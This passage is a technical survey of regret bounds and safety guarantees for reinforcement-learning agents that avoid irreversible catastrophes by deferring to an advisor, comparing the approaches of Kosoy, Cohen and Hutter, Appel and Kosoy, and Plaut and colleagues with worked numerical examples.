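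This argument covers all possible parameter settings, but training finds only some of them and may rarely find those with isolated fatal regions. Nobody has a theory that would settle this. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions can match the same training data and diverge elsewhere. The function a network learns depends on its inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some functions rather than others that come from the architecture, the optimiser and the order of the data. The agenda includes the question of how those biases determine behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

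### Why acting is harder than predicting

An agent's network can represent a model of the world, the value of each action, or a policy. Any class of world models implies a class of value functions no larger than itself, and any class of value functions implies a class of policies no larger than itself. Assuming only a policy class is therefore the weakest assumption, and in reinforcement learning it is often too weak. Suppose an agent goes left or right $H$ times in a row, with a reward at just one of the $2^H$ endpoints. The logarithm of the number of action sequences is only $H\ln 2$, but the agent has to try about half of the endpoints on average. For $H=50$, that is more than $5\times10^{14}$ episodes.

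In classification, a learner can come close to the best function in its class even if no function in the class is right. Doing the same in reinforcement learning can take exponentially many episodes, as the corridor of left and right turns shows, so theorists usually assume realizability. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* suggests this may be reasonable because very large networks may come close enough to the truth. Assuming realizability for world models leads to a well-developed theory. Kosoy's learner makes this assumption, which is the strongest of the three.

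For value functions, most existing algorithms also need the class to satisfy a condition called Bellman completeness. A Bellman backup takes a candidate value function for the next step and computes the values it implies for the current step, which are the immediate reward plus the expected value of the best next action. The class is complete if it contains the backup of every function in it. A larger class can violate this condition even when a smaller one satisfies it, because the backup of an added function may not be in the class. So a bigger network makes it more plausible that the class contains the true value function, but doesn't necessarily make the class complete.

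Whether value-based learning needs completeness is an open problem. Algorithms can learn without it if they can return to states they have already visited and try again. An agent that needs an advisor because it can't return to earlier states can't use these algorithms.

### When the true world is missing from the list

None of these measures settles whether the class contains a true model of the world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that for an agent in the physical world it usually won't. An exact description of the world would need an astronomical number of states, and computing what the world does would take far more computation than the agent can do.

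An example shows how this defeats the safety check. Suppose a hospital agent decides whether to give patients a drug. Its two hypotheses are that the drug is safe for everyone and the doctor always gives it, and that the drug is fatal for everyone and the doctor never gives it. In fact, the drug is fatal only for the one patient in a thousand who also takes a second medicine. The agent can see which medicines each patient takes, but neither hypothesis uses this information.

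The agent delegates the first patient to the doctor, because every action it could take is one the doctor would never take under one of the hypotheses. With a probability of 99.9%, this patient doesn't take the second medicine, and the doctor gives the drug. The probability of the "fatal" hypothesis then drops to zero, and the agent never delegates again. It goes on to treat a thousand patients on average, up to and including the first one it kills, with a posterior that is completely certain throughout.

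A longer list helps only if the agent does not discard the right hypothesis. When every hypothesis is wrong, the posterior generally settles on those that give the highest average probability to what the agent observes, regardless of how much harm their errors would do. Suppose a third hypothesis describes the drug interaction correctly but puts the recovery rate of ordinary patients at 80%, when it is really 90%. Suppose also that the first hypothesis has the right recovery rate but treats the doctor's refusals as chance events that occur with one patient in a thousand.

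Even if the agent delegated every patient, it would still discard the third hypothesis. Per thousand patients, that hypothesis's log-probability relative to the first falls by about 37 because of the recovery rate and rises by only about 8 because it predicts the doctor's refusals, so it becomes about $3\times10^{12}$ times less probable. An error about something harmless thus makes the agent discard the one hypothesis that would have made it ask. A network trained to minimise its average prediction error has the same weakness, since rare cases barely affect the average.

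The agent could sometimes notice that something is wrong with its list, for example if the doctor did something that has a tiny probability under every hypothesis. But in this case the first hypothesis predicts occasional refusals. Someone would have to check whether the refusals cluster among patients on the second medicine, and a designer who thought of that check could have put the interaction on the list.

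### Infinite lists that still contain the truth

One reply is to make the list so long that the true world model is surely on it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows any countable set of world models, such as all those that a computer program can express in a certain sense. In these models, what happens next may depend on the entire past, so the set of states need not be finite.

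The agent collects world models, starting with the most probable, until together they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its posterior, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. To decide whether to delegate, it draws one world model and one model of the advisor from its posterior and calculates the value the advisor would achieve in that world. It delegates if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

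Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the advisor's, and that the probability of delegating goes to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$ that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time by its own action is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

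where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world. The proof uses an imaginary twin of the true world in which all rewards are zero once $E$ has happened. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, the two worlds make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them, and the twin's probability stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true world's. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin is always among the models that the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or delegates. The designer doesn't have to know what $E$ is.

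This result is attractive because it covers catastrophes that nobody has described, but the guarantee now weakens as $1/w(\mu)$ grows, rather than as $N$ grows. If both $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are one in a thousand, a 1% limit on the probability of failure requires $\beta$ to be within $10^{-8}$ of 1. Under a prior that halves the probability with each additional bit of program length, a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a prior probability of about $10^{-301}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the advisor act for a long time first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. How well this works depends on how much the candidate worlds differ in that period.

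The results on performance and delegation also hold only in the limit and give no rate. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments, and they call the agent intractable except for very simple model classes. Listing all computable worlds makes the realizability assumption harmless, but the list is far too long to compute with. Any list short enough to compute with brings back the hospital agent's problem.

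One part of their proof might improve Kosoy's bound, though. It shows that the posterior probability of the truth falls below $1/c$ times its prior with probability at most $1/c$. For a uniform prior over $N$ hypotheses, this limits the chance of discarding the truth to $\eta N$ in each world, not just on average. That term then wouldn't need the extra factor of $N$ in the corollary, but the other terms would still need a separate argument.

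*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) removes the world models. Its agent only imitates the advisor, so it needs a countable list of possible advisor policies. At each step it keeps the policies that are still reasonably probable and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose two policies remain, and one takes the first of two actions with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, while the other takes each with probability 0.5. The agent then takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks the advisor with the remaining probability of 0.2.

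If $\theta_t$ is the probability of a query at step $t$, the expected sum of all the $\theta_t^3$ is at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the advisor's true policy. The parameter $\alpha$ determines how improbable a policy must be before the agent ignores it. Since $\alpha$ should be well below $w$, the bound in effect grows as $1/w^4$.

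The bound is very loose, at least in the example that Cohen and colleagues simulated. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave for good once the recommendations clearly don't fit their tastes. The imitator had about half a million possible policies to consider and $\alpha=10^{-14}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times on average, and no client ever left. The formula gives a limit of about $2\times10^{50}$ queries. The method may therefore need far fewer queries than such theorems allow, but the theorem can't be the reason for trusting it. The list of policies in this test also included the true one.

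Their theorem about rare events gives a similarly weak numerical bound on the probability that the imitator causes some bad event, given how improbable the event would be under the advisor. With ten equally probable policies, ten actions and $\alpha=0.001$, the bound for even a single step is below 1 only if the event's probability under the advisor is less than about $10^{-5900}$, so in practice the theorem is only informative about things the advisor would never do. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is often infeasible, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They consider it plausible that the imitator avoids bad events if the best approximation on its list does, but they don't prove it.

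### Hypotheses that leave something open

Another reply drops realizability, the requirement that some hypothesis be completely right. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that nearly all theoretical research on reinforcement learning assumes realizability, although the real world is more complex than any model. Infra-Bayesianism, the framework she developed with Alexander Appel, is meant for agents that have no completely correct hypothesis.

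A hypothesis in this framework is a set of probability distributions. For example, the hospital agent could hypothesize that 90% of ordinary patients recover, and make no claim about patients who take the second medicine. The corresponding set contains every distribution with that recovery rate, including the true one. The agent judges an action by its worst case over the set, so it has to consider that a patient on the second medicine might die. It can do this without knowing about the interaction, as long as its hypothesis doesn't rule the interaction out.

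Appel and Kosoy derive regret bounds for learning with such hypotheses. At each round, the environment's distribution can be any member of the true hypothesis's set, and it can depend on everything the agent has done so far. Regret is the difference between the best reward the agent could guarantee in the worst case if it knew the true hypothesis and the reward it actually gets. Their estimation method works like a betting market in which each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are inaccurate. The odds keep total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever, and the predictions can't stay inaccurate.

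With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total estimation error for a list of $N$ hypotheses is at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$. For ten hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, this is 7.6, and doubling the list adds only 0.7. For infinite classes, $N$ is replaced by a covering number, the smallest number of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is close to one of them. The bound has the logarithmic form that a network would need, and it does not require exact realizability.

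Besides estimation, a regret bound depends on how much an action can reveal. For worlds with $S$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the bound on regret after $T$ episodes is of order $H\sqrt{S^3|\mathcal{A}|T}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states, ten actions and ten steps per episode, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 per episode after on the order of $10^{11}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and it is still open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same dependence on $T$.

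The episodes are a bigger problem than the numbers. In this framework, each decision is the choice of a policy for a complete episode, the comparison gives every episode the same fresh start, and there is no advisor. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes traps as a separate open problem that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve. The worst-case criterion would make the hospital agent cautious about the second medicine, but a theorem that covers both traps and this kind of hypothesis would have to combine the criterion with delegation. The theorem would also need the true hypothesis to be on the list in the weaker sense. If every hypothesis contains too strong a claim about those patients, the agent fails as before.

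### Do deep learning agents already have a regret bound?

In online discussion of her work, Kosoy has claimed that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over possible worlds, weighted by their prior probability. She thinks this also holds for deep reinforcement learning, but that theorists can't yet describe the right prior or the rate. She mentions results on what three-layer networks can learn from fixed data as a possible starting point.

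The claim is a reasonable conjecture about why deep learning works so well, but it would be trivial without the word "natural", since an agent that always takes action $a$ has no regret under a prior that is certain of a world where $a$ is best. Kosoy herself says little can be proved about deep Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, because deep learning is so poorly understood.

For worlds with traps, however, the claim fails for many common algorithms. In the earlier problem where the choice between $a$ and $b$ recurs, an agent that explores at random on 1% of its steps ends up in the trap in both worlds, and its normalised regret approaches 1 as the horizon grows, whatever the prior over the two worlds. Such an agent can have vanishing Bayesian regret only if its prior gives no weight to worlds where exploration leads into traps. If an agent's parameters stay fixed after training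 and it cannot learn from its current input, its regret vanishes only if it was already nearly optimal in almost every world that the prior covers.

Even if somebody found a suitable prior, a small Bayesian regret would not rule out disaster, because a world with a prior probability of 0.001 in which the agent dies immediately adds at most 0.001 to the average. The delegating agent's safety check also requires the individual hypotheses, and the agent can't get them from a prior that exists only in a proof about it.

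### The cost of exact calculation

Even with a good list of world models, Kosoy's algorithm has to go through the whole list at least twice per step, once for the safety check and once for the update.

An engineer could run this check today over a moderately long list, such as a thousand neural networks. A network with a billion parameters needs roughly two billion operations to produce one prediction. One prediction from each of the thousand therefore needs $2\times10^{12}$ operations, which takes a few milliseconds on hardware that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second. The networks would occupy about two terabytes of memory. But a thousand networks cover only a tiny fraction of the possible parameter settings, and running the check exactly doesn't help if they all share the hospital agent's blind spot.

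Planning an optimal policy for each drawn hypothesis is harder. With a table of 10,000 states and ten actions, the usual method takes up to $10^9$ operations per pass, and a long horizon may require many passes. A software agent has too many states to list in a table. An 80 by 24 terminal screen with 95 possible characters in each position has about $10^{3797}$ states.

Approximate planning is less dangerous than an approximate posterior. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the check keeps the agent out of traps however poor its plan is. Poor planning still lowers reward, and it can also lead to more delegations, because the proof that delegations eventually stop assumes that the agent intends actions the advisor takes reasonably often. A poor approximation of the posterior can remove the true hypothesis from the list, and with it the protection against traps.

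AISI lists this as an open question and knows of no prior work on it. AISI asks for a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and makes it possible to compute both optimal plans and Bayesian regret in time polynomial in the description length. The aim is a guarantee for agents that can run on the hardware used for today's largest models.

### Cheaper substitutes for the posterior

Without such a prior, practitioners use approximations that indicate how uncertain a network is, and an agent can delegate when the uncertainty is high. This can work well enough for ordinary errors, but rare fatal events are much harder to handle because the relevant hypothesis may have a very small probability. In the example with ten hypotheses, the bound requires $\eta$ to be about 0.001, so the agent must keep track of every hypothesis more probable than that.

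An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting points. The agent asks for help when the networks disagree. Even if the networks were independent draws from the exact posterior, an ensemble of ten would miss a hypothesis whose posterior probability is 0.001 about 99% of the time. It would take about 3,000 networks to include that hypothesis with 95% probability. Real networks aren't draws from the posterior. They share data and architecture, so they may make the same mistake, and their agreement doesn't imply a regret bound.

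Dropout takes less computation because it needs only one network. The agent runs the network several times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and treats the spread of the outputs as its uncertainty. But this spread depends on the fraction of units the designer chose to switch off. Repeating every training example a thousand times would change neither the best-fitting network nor the spread, but it would make an exact posterior much more certain. So dropout with a fixed rate does not guarantee that the agent will ask for advice before a fatal action, or that it will eventually stop asking.

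More of the theory applies to last-layer Bayesian methods. The developer freezes all of the network except its final layer and treats the outputs of the frozen part as a fixed set of features. The developer can then compute an exact posterior over the last layer's weights, and each update takes on the order of $d^2$ operations for $d$ features. For linear models, the eluder dimension is roughly $d$, and some regret bounds grow linearly with the dimension. Appel and Kosoy obtain the same linear growth for their robust version.

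These bounds require the true function to be linear in the features, so they still need realizability, now as an assumption about the frozen part of the network. If that part gives a patient on the second medicine almost the same features as any other patient, the last layer will be equally confident about both. Its calculation is correct for those features, but they barely reflect the relevant difference between the patients.

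In amortised inference, a network learns to produce the posterior directly. Developers draw many simulated worlds from a prior, generate observations in each, and train the network to infer the world from the observations. A single pass through the trained network then replaces the whole update. Training optimises average accuracy over the simulated worlds, which gives almost no protection against errors about rare ones. Suppose a fatal world has a probability of one in a million, and the network puts it at one in a billion. This raises the average training loss by about six millionths of a unit (in natural logarithms), far less than the noise in most training runs. The network could therefore be off by a factor of a thousand on the one hypothesis that should have made the agent delegate, without any visible effect on the loss.

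More training on the situations the agent meets doesn't remove this difficulty. AISI notes that online training gives only an average-case regret bound, so individual errors can still occur. In its agenda, AISI asks whether an oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret, and it knows of no prior work on this. Kosoy's theorem answers a version of the question for an agent with an exact posterior over a short list of world models that includes the true one. None of the four substitutes comes with a comparable theorem for deep networks.

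## Asking when a situation is unlike any seen before

Plaut and colleagues designed a learner that doesn't need a list of worlds or a posterior. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent measures how far the current state is from earlier states in which the advisor took that action. If one of them is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

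The rule would have helped the hospital agent whose two hypotheses left out the second medicine. Suppose a patient's state is a list of numbers, one of which is 1 if the patient takes that medicine and 0 otherwise. The first patient who takes it is at a distance of at least 1 from everyone the doctor has treated so far, so an agent with a threshold below 1 hands the patient to the doctor, even if nobody suspects an interaction. But the agent also asks about the first patient with any other new feature, harmless or not, and in a world with many features these questions become the rule's main drawback.

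### Similar states, similar advice

Distance helps only if advice carries over from one state to a similar one. To state this precisely, let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. Let $\pi(s)$ be the action the advisor takes in $s$. States are points in an $n$-dimensional space. Local generalization is the assumption that for some number $L$, all states $s$ and $s'$ and all steps $t$,

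$$|\mu_t(s,\pi(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi(s'))|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

Both terms on the left concern the state $s$, but the first uses the advice for $s$ and the second uses the advice for $s'$. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, so a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location probably is too. If $L$ is 0.01 per millimetre, ignoring the larger spot adds at most 0.001 to the risk, compared with what the doctor would have done.

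Local generalization, with the constant $2L$, follows from the more familiar assumption that the risk of each action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, provided the advisor always takes the safest action.

The inequality rules out abrupt changes in danger between nearby states. If an action is certain to be fatal in $s$ while the advisor's action there is safe, the advisor can't take that fatal action in any state less than $1/L$ away from $s$. A software agent can easily encounter environments where the inequality fails. For example, deleting a database is harmless on a test server but ruinous on the live one, and the two screens may differ by only a few characters in the command prompt.

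Plaut and colleagues would reply that these two states are not really similar and that a better encoding would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or $L$, only the distances to its stored states. But someone has to supply distances that reflect the danger before the agent has experienced it.

### One step of the algorithm

Plaut and colleagues give a concrete version for two actions. Here $T$ is again the length of the whole run. The designer chooses a radius $r$ and a budget of $k$ random questions, and gives the agent a finite set of policies with equal weights. At each step, the agent does the following:

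1. It proposes an action at random, with a probability equal to the total weight of the policies that recommend it.
2. It searches its stored states for those in which the advisor took the proposed action. If none is within $r$ of the current state, it delegates and stores the state with the advisor's action.
3. If there is one within $r$, it takes the proposed action.
4. With probability $k/T$, whether or not it delegated, it uses the advisor's answer for this state to update its weights. It divides the weight of every policy that disagrees with the advisor by $e$, about 2.7, and rescales. If it hasn't delegated, this takes an extra query.

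Suppose the doctor ignores spots under 6 mm and orders a biopsy for larger ones. The agent has stored one ignored spot of 3 mm and one biopsied spot of 7 mm, and $r$ is 0.2 mm. If the agent proposes to ignore a 3.1 mm spot, it goes ahead. If it proposes a biopsy for the same spot, it asks, because the nearest biopsied spot differs by 3.9 mm. For a 5 mm spot, it asks in either case.

After the agent has asked many questions, it can make unassisted mistakes only on spots near 6 mm. For example, if it has stored a 5.95 mm spot that was ignored, it might wrongly ignore one of 6.04 mm. With $L$ at 0.01 per millimetre, that mistake adds at most 0.0009 to the risk.

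### Why the total risk has to vanish

Learning theory often defines success as an average regret that goes to zero, but this standard is far too weak for catastrophes. The probability of getting through a run without one is the product of $\mu_t$ over all its steps. Suppose the advisor is perfectly safe, while the agent has a $1/\sqrt{T}$ risk of catastrophe at each of $T$ steps. The agent's average regret goes to zero as $T$ grows. But in a run of a million steps, its risk is 0.001 per step, and its chance of survival is $0.999^{1{,}000{,}000}$, less than $10^{-434}$.

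Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero. They measure it both as a difference between logarithms of the two products and as a simple sum,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,\pi(s_t))-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's states and actions. The two versions have similar bounds as long as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at any one step isn't close to zero. If the advisor is perfectly safe, a sum of 0.01 means that the agent's chance of catastrophe during the entire run is at most 1%.

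This requirement compares separate runs of different lengths. The total can be smaller in a longer run because an agent set up for one uses a smaller radius, which makes it more careful from its first step. Within a single run, the total can't shrink because it is a sum of non-negative terms.

The designer has to know $T$ for this. Plaut and colleagues write that the standard "doubling trick" removes the requirement. The agent runs the algorithm for a short period, restarts it for one twice as long, and so on. This works for average regret, but it can't make the total go to zero, because any risk the agent took in an early period stays in the sum no matter how long the later periods are.

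### From prediction to irreversible worlds

The 2025 proof covers both reward and safety. It starts from an easy problem and reaches the hard one through three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to the next.

In the easy problem, the learner predicts the advisor's action and sees the correct answer after every guess. Plaut and colleagues assume realizability, meaning that some policy in the class always agrees with the advisor. If the class has Littlestone dimension $d$, the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes. If it has only a finite VC dimension $d$, the number of mistakes is of order $d\log T+1/\sigma$ when the states are $\sigma$-smooth. States are $\sigma$-smooth if the probability that the next state falls in any given region is at most $1/\sigma$ times that region's probability under some fixed baseline distribution.

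A learner that needs feedback on every round can be turned into an agent that asks for it only occasionally. The agent asks on each step with probability $k/T$ and trains the learner only on the steps where it asks. Because those steps are a random sample, each mistake on them represents about $T/k$ mistakes overall. If the learner makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ rounds, the agent makes at most $(T/k)R(k)$ mistakes in $T$ steps.

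**Occasional feedback to avoiding catastrophe.** The agent now adds the distance check. It carries out a mistaken proposal only within $r$ of a state where the advisor took that action, so each mistake adds at most $Lr$ to the risk. The total regret is therefore at most

$$L\,r\,\frac{T}{k}\,R(k).$$

The agent needs both parts. Without the distance check, mistakes are rare but any one may be fatal. An agent that only copied the advice from the nearest stored state would make small mistakes, but it might make them at almost every step, for a total loss of up to $LrT$. It can't make $r$ much smaller than $T^{-1/n}$, because covering an $n$-dimensional space that finely takes about $T$ questions. The bound would then be $LT^{1-1/n}$, which doesn't go to zero.

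Realizability matters for the same reason. Without it, typical bounds allow on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ more mistakes than the best policy in the class makes, even with full feedback. At the smallest feasible radius, the total is then of order $T^{1/2-1/n}$, which doesn't go to zero in two or more dimensions.

The number of questions is also limited. The agent asks $k$ random questions on average, plus a question whenever a state is unfamiliar. If its proposal in an unfamiliar state was wrong, the step is among the mistakes already counted in the proof. If the proposal was right, the state is more than $r$ away from every stored state with the same advice, so a region of diameter $D$ has room for only about $(D/r)^n$ such states per action.

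**Avoiding catastrophe to high reward.** The last reduction doesn't change the algorithm, even though an agent that waits forever may avoid every catastrophe and earn nothing. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, so its behaviour can't depend on $\mu_t$, and the bound holds for every $\mu_t$ that satisfies local generalization. In the Heaven or Hell problem, one such $\mu_t$ counts every next state other than Heaven as a catastrophe. An agent that waits while its advisor would go to Heaven has a large regret under this $\mu_t$, so the bound excludes it.

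More generally, the proof picks an arbitrary set of states for each step and lets $\mu_t$ be the probability that the next state is in that set. Let $C$ be the bound on total catastrophe regret. At every step, the agent's probability of being in any set of states is then at most $C$ lower than that of an advisor who started from the same place. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in worse states reduces reward by at most $C$ per step, or $CT$ in total, and each wrong action reduces it by at most 1 more. $C$ must vanish as $T$ grows to keep the bound on lost reward from growing linearly.

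This argument requires local generalization to hold for the world's transitions. In state $s$, following the advice for $s'$ instead of the advice for $s$ may change the probability of any set of next states by at most $L\lVert s-s'\rVert$.

Plaut and colleagues choose $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $r=T^{-1/(n+1)}$. The final bounds are

$$\text{regret}=O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\tfrac1\sigma\right)\right),\qquad \text{queries}=O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d+\tfrac1\sigma+\mathbb{E}[D^n]\right)\right),$$

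where $D$ is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. With a finite Littlestone dimension, the terms with $\sigma$ disappear and the states need not be smooth.

In a one-dimensional run of $10^8$ steps, with $d$, $L$ and $D$ set to 1 and constants and logarithms ignored, the radius is 0.0001 and the agent asks a random question on 1% of steps. It makes about 100 mistakes, each with an added risk of at most 0.0001, so the total catastrophe regret is at most 0.01. The bound on lost reward is a million units, or 0.01 per step.

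### The price of dimension

Per step, both bounds shrink as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so halving them takes $2^{2n+2}$ times as many steps, which is 16 times as many for $n=1$, about 4 million times for $n=10$ and about $6\times10^{60}$ times for $n=100$. With these settings, the algorithm's random questions alone take up a share $k/T$ of all steps, so the slow decline is not only due to slack in the proof. In a run of $10^8$ steps, that share is 1% for $n=1$, 43% for $n=10$ and 91% for $n=100$.

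Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large $n$ and attribute this to the number of questions it takes to cover the space. They point out that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 bound for infinite worlds, where every error is recoverable, has the same exponent. So the traps don't seem to cause the large exponent.

The covering argument depends on where the visited states lie. Photographs, for example, occupy a tiny and fairly low-dimensional part of the space of all pixel values, and a designer who knew the lower dimension could set $k$ and $r$ accordingly. The corresponding dimension for a software agent's states is an empirical question.

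The bound looks much better for large policy classes. Regret grows only linearly with $d$, which is at most $\log_2 N$ for a class of $N$ policies, whereas Kosoy's bound contains powers of $N$. This is possible because the agent only has to avoid mistakes that are far from any relevant advice.

The dimension $n$ of the state space undoes most of this gain. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a Littlestone dimension $d$ of at most $1.6\times10^{10}$. If $d=10^{10}$ and the designer accepts random questions on 10% of steps and an average regret of 0.1, then with $L=1$ the regret per step is about $10rd$, so the radius $r$ has to be $10^{-12}$. Covering a space of diameter 1 with that radius takes about $10^{12n}$ questions. If these questions may take up another 10% of steps, the run has to last $10^{13}$ steps for $n=1$ and $10^{121}$ for $n=10$.

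The VC dimension would not help in many digital environments, because their states are not smooth. If actions can lead with certainty to any one of $M$ states, no baseline distribution can give each of them a probability above $1/M$, so $1/\sigma$ is at least $M$. The number of states, which is extremely large for a terminal, then reappears in the bound.

In one dimension, Plaut and colleagues have a separate algorithm whose guarantee has no hidden constants. It divides the line into short intervals, asks the advisor once in each, and splits any interval that the agent visits often. Suppose the advisor's policy switches action once, as the doctor's does at 6 mm, and sizes are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $L=1$ and $10^8$ steps, the agent can keep its total regret below 0.0004 with at most 5 million questions, even if an adversary picks every input. Policies of this kind have an infinite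 Littlestone dimension, so a finite Littlestone dimension is not always necessary. It is still unknown whether a finite VC dimension is enough against such an adversary.

### Two impossibility results

Plaut and colleagues show that the assumption of local generalization isn't enough by itself. Without a limit on the complexity of the advisor's policy, any algorithm that asks for help at a sublinear rate causes catastrophe with a probability that approaches 1 in the worst case, even if the advisor is perfectly safe.

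The construction divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections, and inputs arrive uniformly at random. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the risk of the other rises from zero at the section's edges to $L/(2f)$ in the middle. Which action is safe varies independently between sections, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others.

An agent that asks $Q$ times, with $Q$ much smaller than $f$, has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess has an average risk of $L/(4f)$, so the total regret is about $LT/(8f)$. With $f=\sqrt{QT}$, this becomes

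$$\frac{L}{8}\sqrt{\frac{T}{Q}},$$

which grows without limit whenever $Q$ is sublinear. For $L=1$, a million steps and a thousand questions, the regret is about 4 and the agent survives with a probability of about 2%. For $10^8$ steps and 10,000 questions, the probability is about 4 in a million.

The worst-case world is different for each $T$. In any one of these worlds, an agent with enough time could ask in every section. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers all these worlds, but it does not rule out success in a particular one.

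A simple policy class isn't enough either. In a second construction, the advisor takes action 1 in a single section and action 0 everywhere else, and any departure from its policy is immediately fatal. This policy is an interval, and the class of intervals has a VC dimension of only 2. But local generalization fails because a fatal state can be right next to a safe one with different advice.

With a million steps and a thousand questions, there are about 31,600 sections, so the agent has roughly a 3% chance of asking in the special one. About 32 inputs fall into that section during the run. If the agent takes action 0 wherever it hasn't asked, it dies at the first of these inputs. If it tries action 1 in another section, it dies there. So it dies in about 97% of runs. Using a smaller network would not remove the need for meaningful distances.

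### Distances, policy classes and covers

The guarantee requires perfect distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, and building one remains a major open problem. Detectors for neural networks usually flag statistically unusual inputs, and Plaut and colleagues leave open whether the distances these detectors measure satisfy local generalization. Such a detector may not flag the live database.

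Even a detector with a low error rate can lead to fatal mistakes. In the one-dimensional example with $10^8$ steps, the agent made about 100 mistakes with a total risk of at most 0.01. If the detector wrongly classifies the state as familiar for 1% of these mistakes, and those mistakes are fatal, the agent makes one fatal mistake on average.

The agent must also know a policy class that contains the advisor's policy, an assumption called realizability. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the advisor on 1% of steps, the agent in the same example may make a million mistakes instead of 100. If the distances are correct, each mistake still adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, but the bound on the total rises from 0.01 to 100, which guarantees nothing. The distance check is still somewhat useful when realizability fails, because it limits the risk at each step.

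A further assumption is full observability, meaning that the agent observes the complete state. If the hospital's records omit the second medicine, two patients with the same record are at distance zero, and the agent can't tell that one of them needs the doctor.

The algorithm can also require a huge amount of computation. When the policy class has finite VC dimension, it may still be infinite, so the agent keeps weights only for a cover, a finite set that contains a close approximation to each policy in the class. For VC dimension $d$, a cover fine enough for the proof can have up to $(41T)^d$ members. With $d=10$ and $T$ equal to a million steps, that is about $10^{76}$ policies. Regret depends only on the natural logarithm of this number, which is about 175, but the algorithm has to update every weight separately.

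Plaut and colleagues hope to avoid explicit covers by repeatedly calling an optimiser to find the best policy for given data. Training a network is roughly one such call. But the theory assumes that the optimiser finds the best policy or comes provably close, and nobody can guarantee that for deep networks. In their conference slides, Plaut and colleagues list applications to reinforcement learning and language models as future work.

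### Whether pretraining could replace the questions

Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent an initial data set so that it asks fewer questions. The agent could then treat a state as familiar without having asked about it. They expect this to improve the bounds significantly, but they don't derive the improved bounds.

To replace questions to the advisor, a data set must contain states together with the advisor's actions, and it must cover the states the agent will meet. Covering the whole state space takes as many examples as questions. If each example covers a radius of one tenth of the space's diameter, that is on the order of $10^{10}$ examples in 10 dimensions and $10^{100}$ in 100. Offline data therefore helps if deployment stays close to the data, but a new kind of task may still require a great many questions.

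Language models learn from trillions of words before deployment, but most of this text doesn't pair a state the agent could be in with what its advisor would do there. It comes from millions of people who disagree with each other and sometimes describe mistakes approvingly. The trained network also doesn't store the examples in a form that lets it look up the one nearest to its current situation. Recorded demonstrations of people doing the agent's own tasks fit the theory much better, but developers have far fewer of them.

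Pretraining may also supply the distances that the algorithm needs. A network that has read about test servers and live servers may represent the two very differently even if their screens are nearly identical, and its representation may have fewer dimensions than the raw screen. Pretraining makes some policies much more likely than others, which could reduce the effective complexity of the policy class. Neither effect is guaranteed. Training rewards the network for predicting text, so the network may not separate two states whose only important difference is a rare and fatal one.

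### Matching the advisor or approaching the optimum

Regret here is relative to the advisor, so an agent whose advisor always waits can also wait forever and have zero regret. Kosoy's agent eventually does nearly as well as the best possible policy if its advisor is sane, but her theorem doesn't cover an advisor who never takes an optimal action.

The difference comes partly from what the two agents observe. Kosoy's agent knows the rewards and can work out which of the advisor's occasional actions are worth repeating. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only from the advisor's choices, so it has no basis for improving on them. But its guarantee still holds for an advisor who sometimes enters traps, though the agent may then enter traps about as often as the advisor would.

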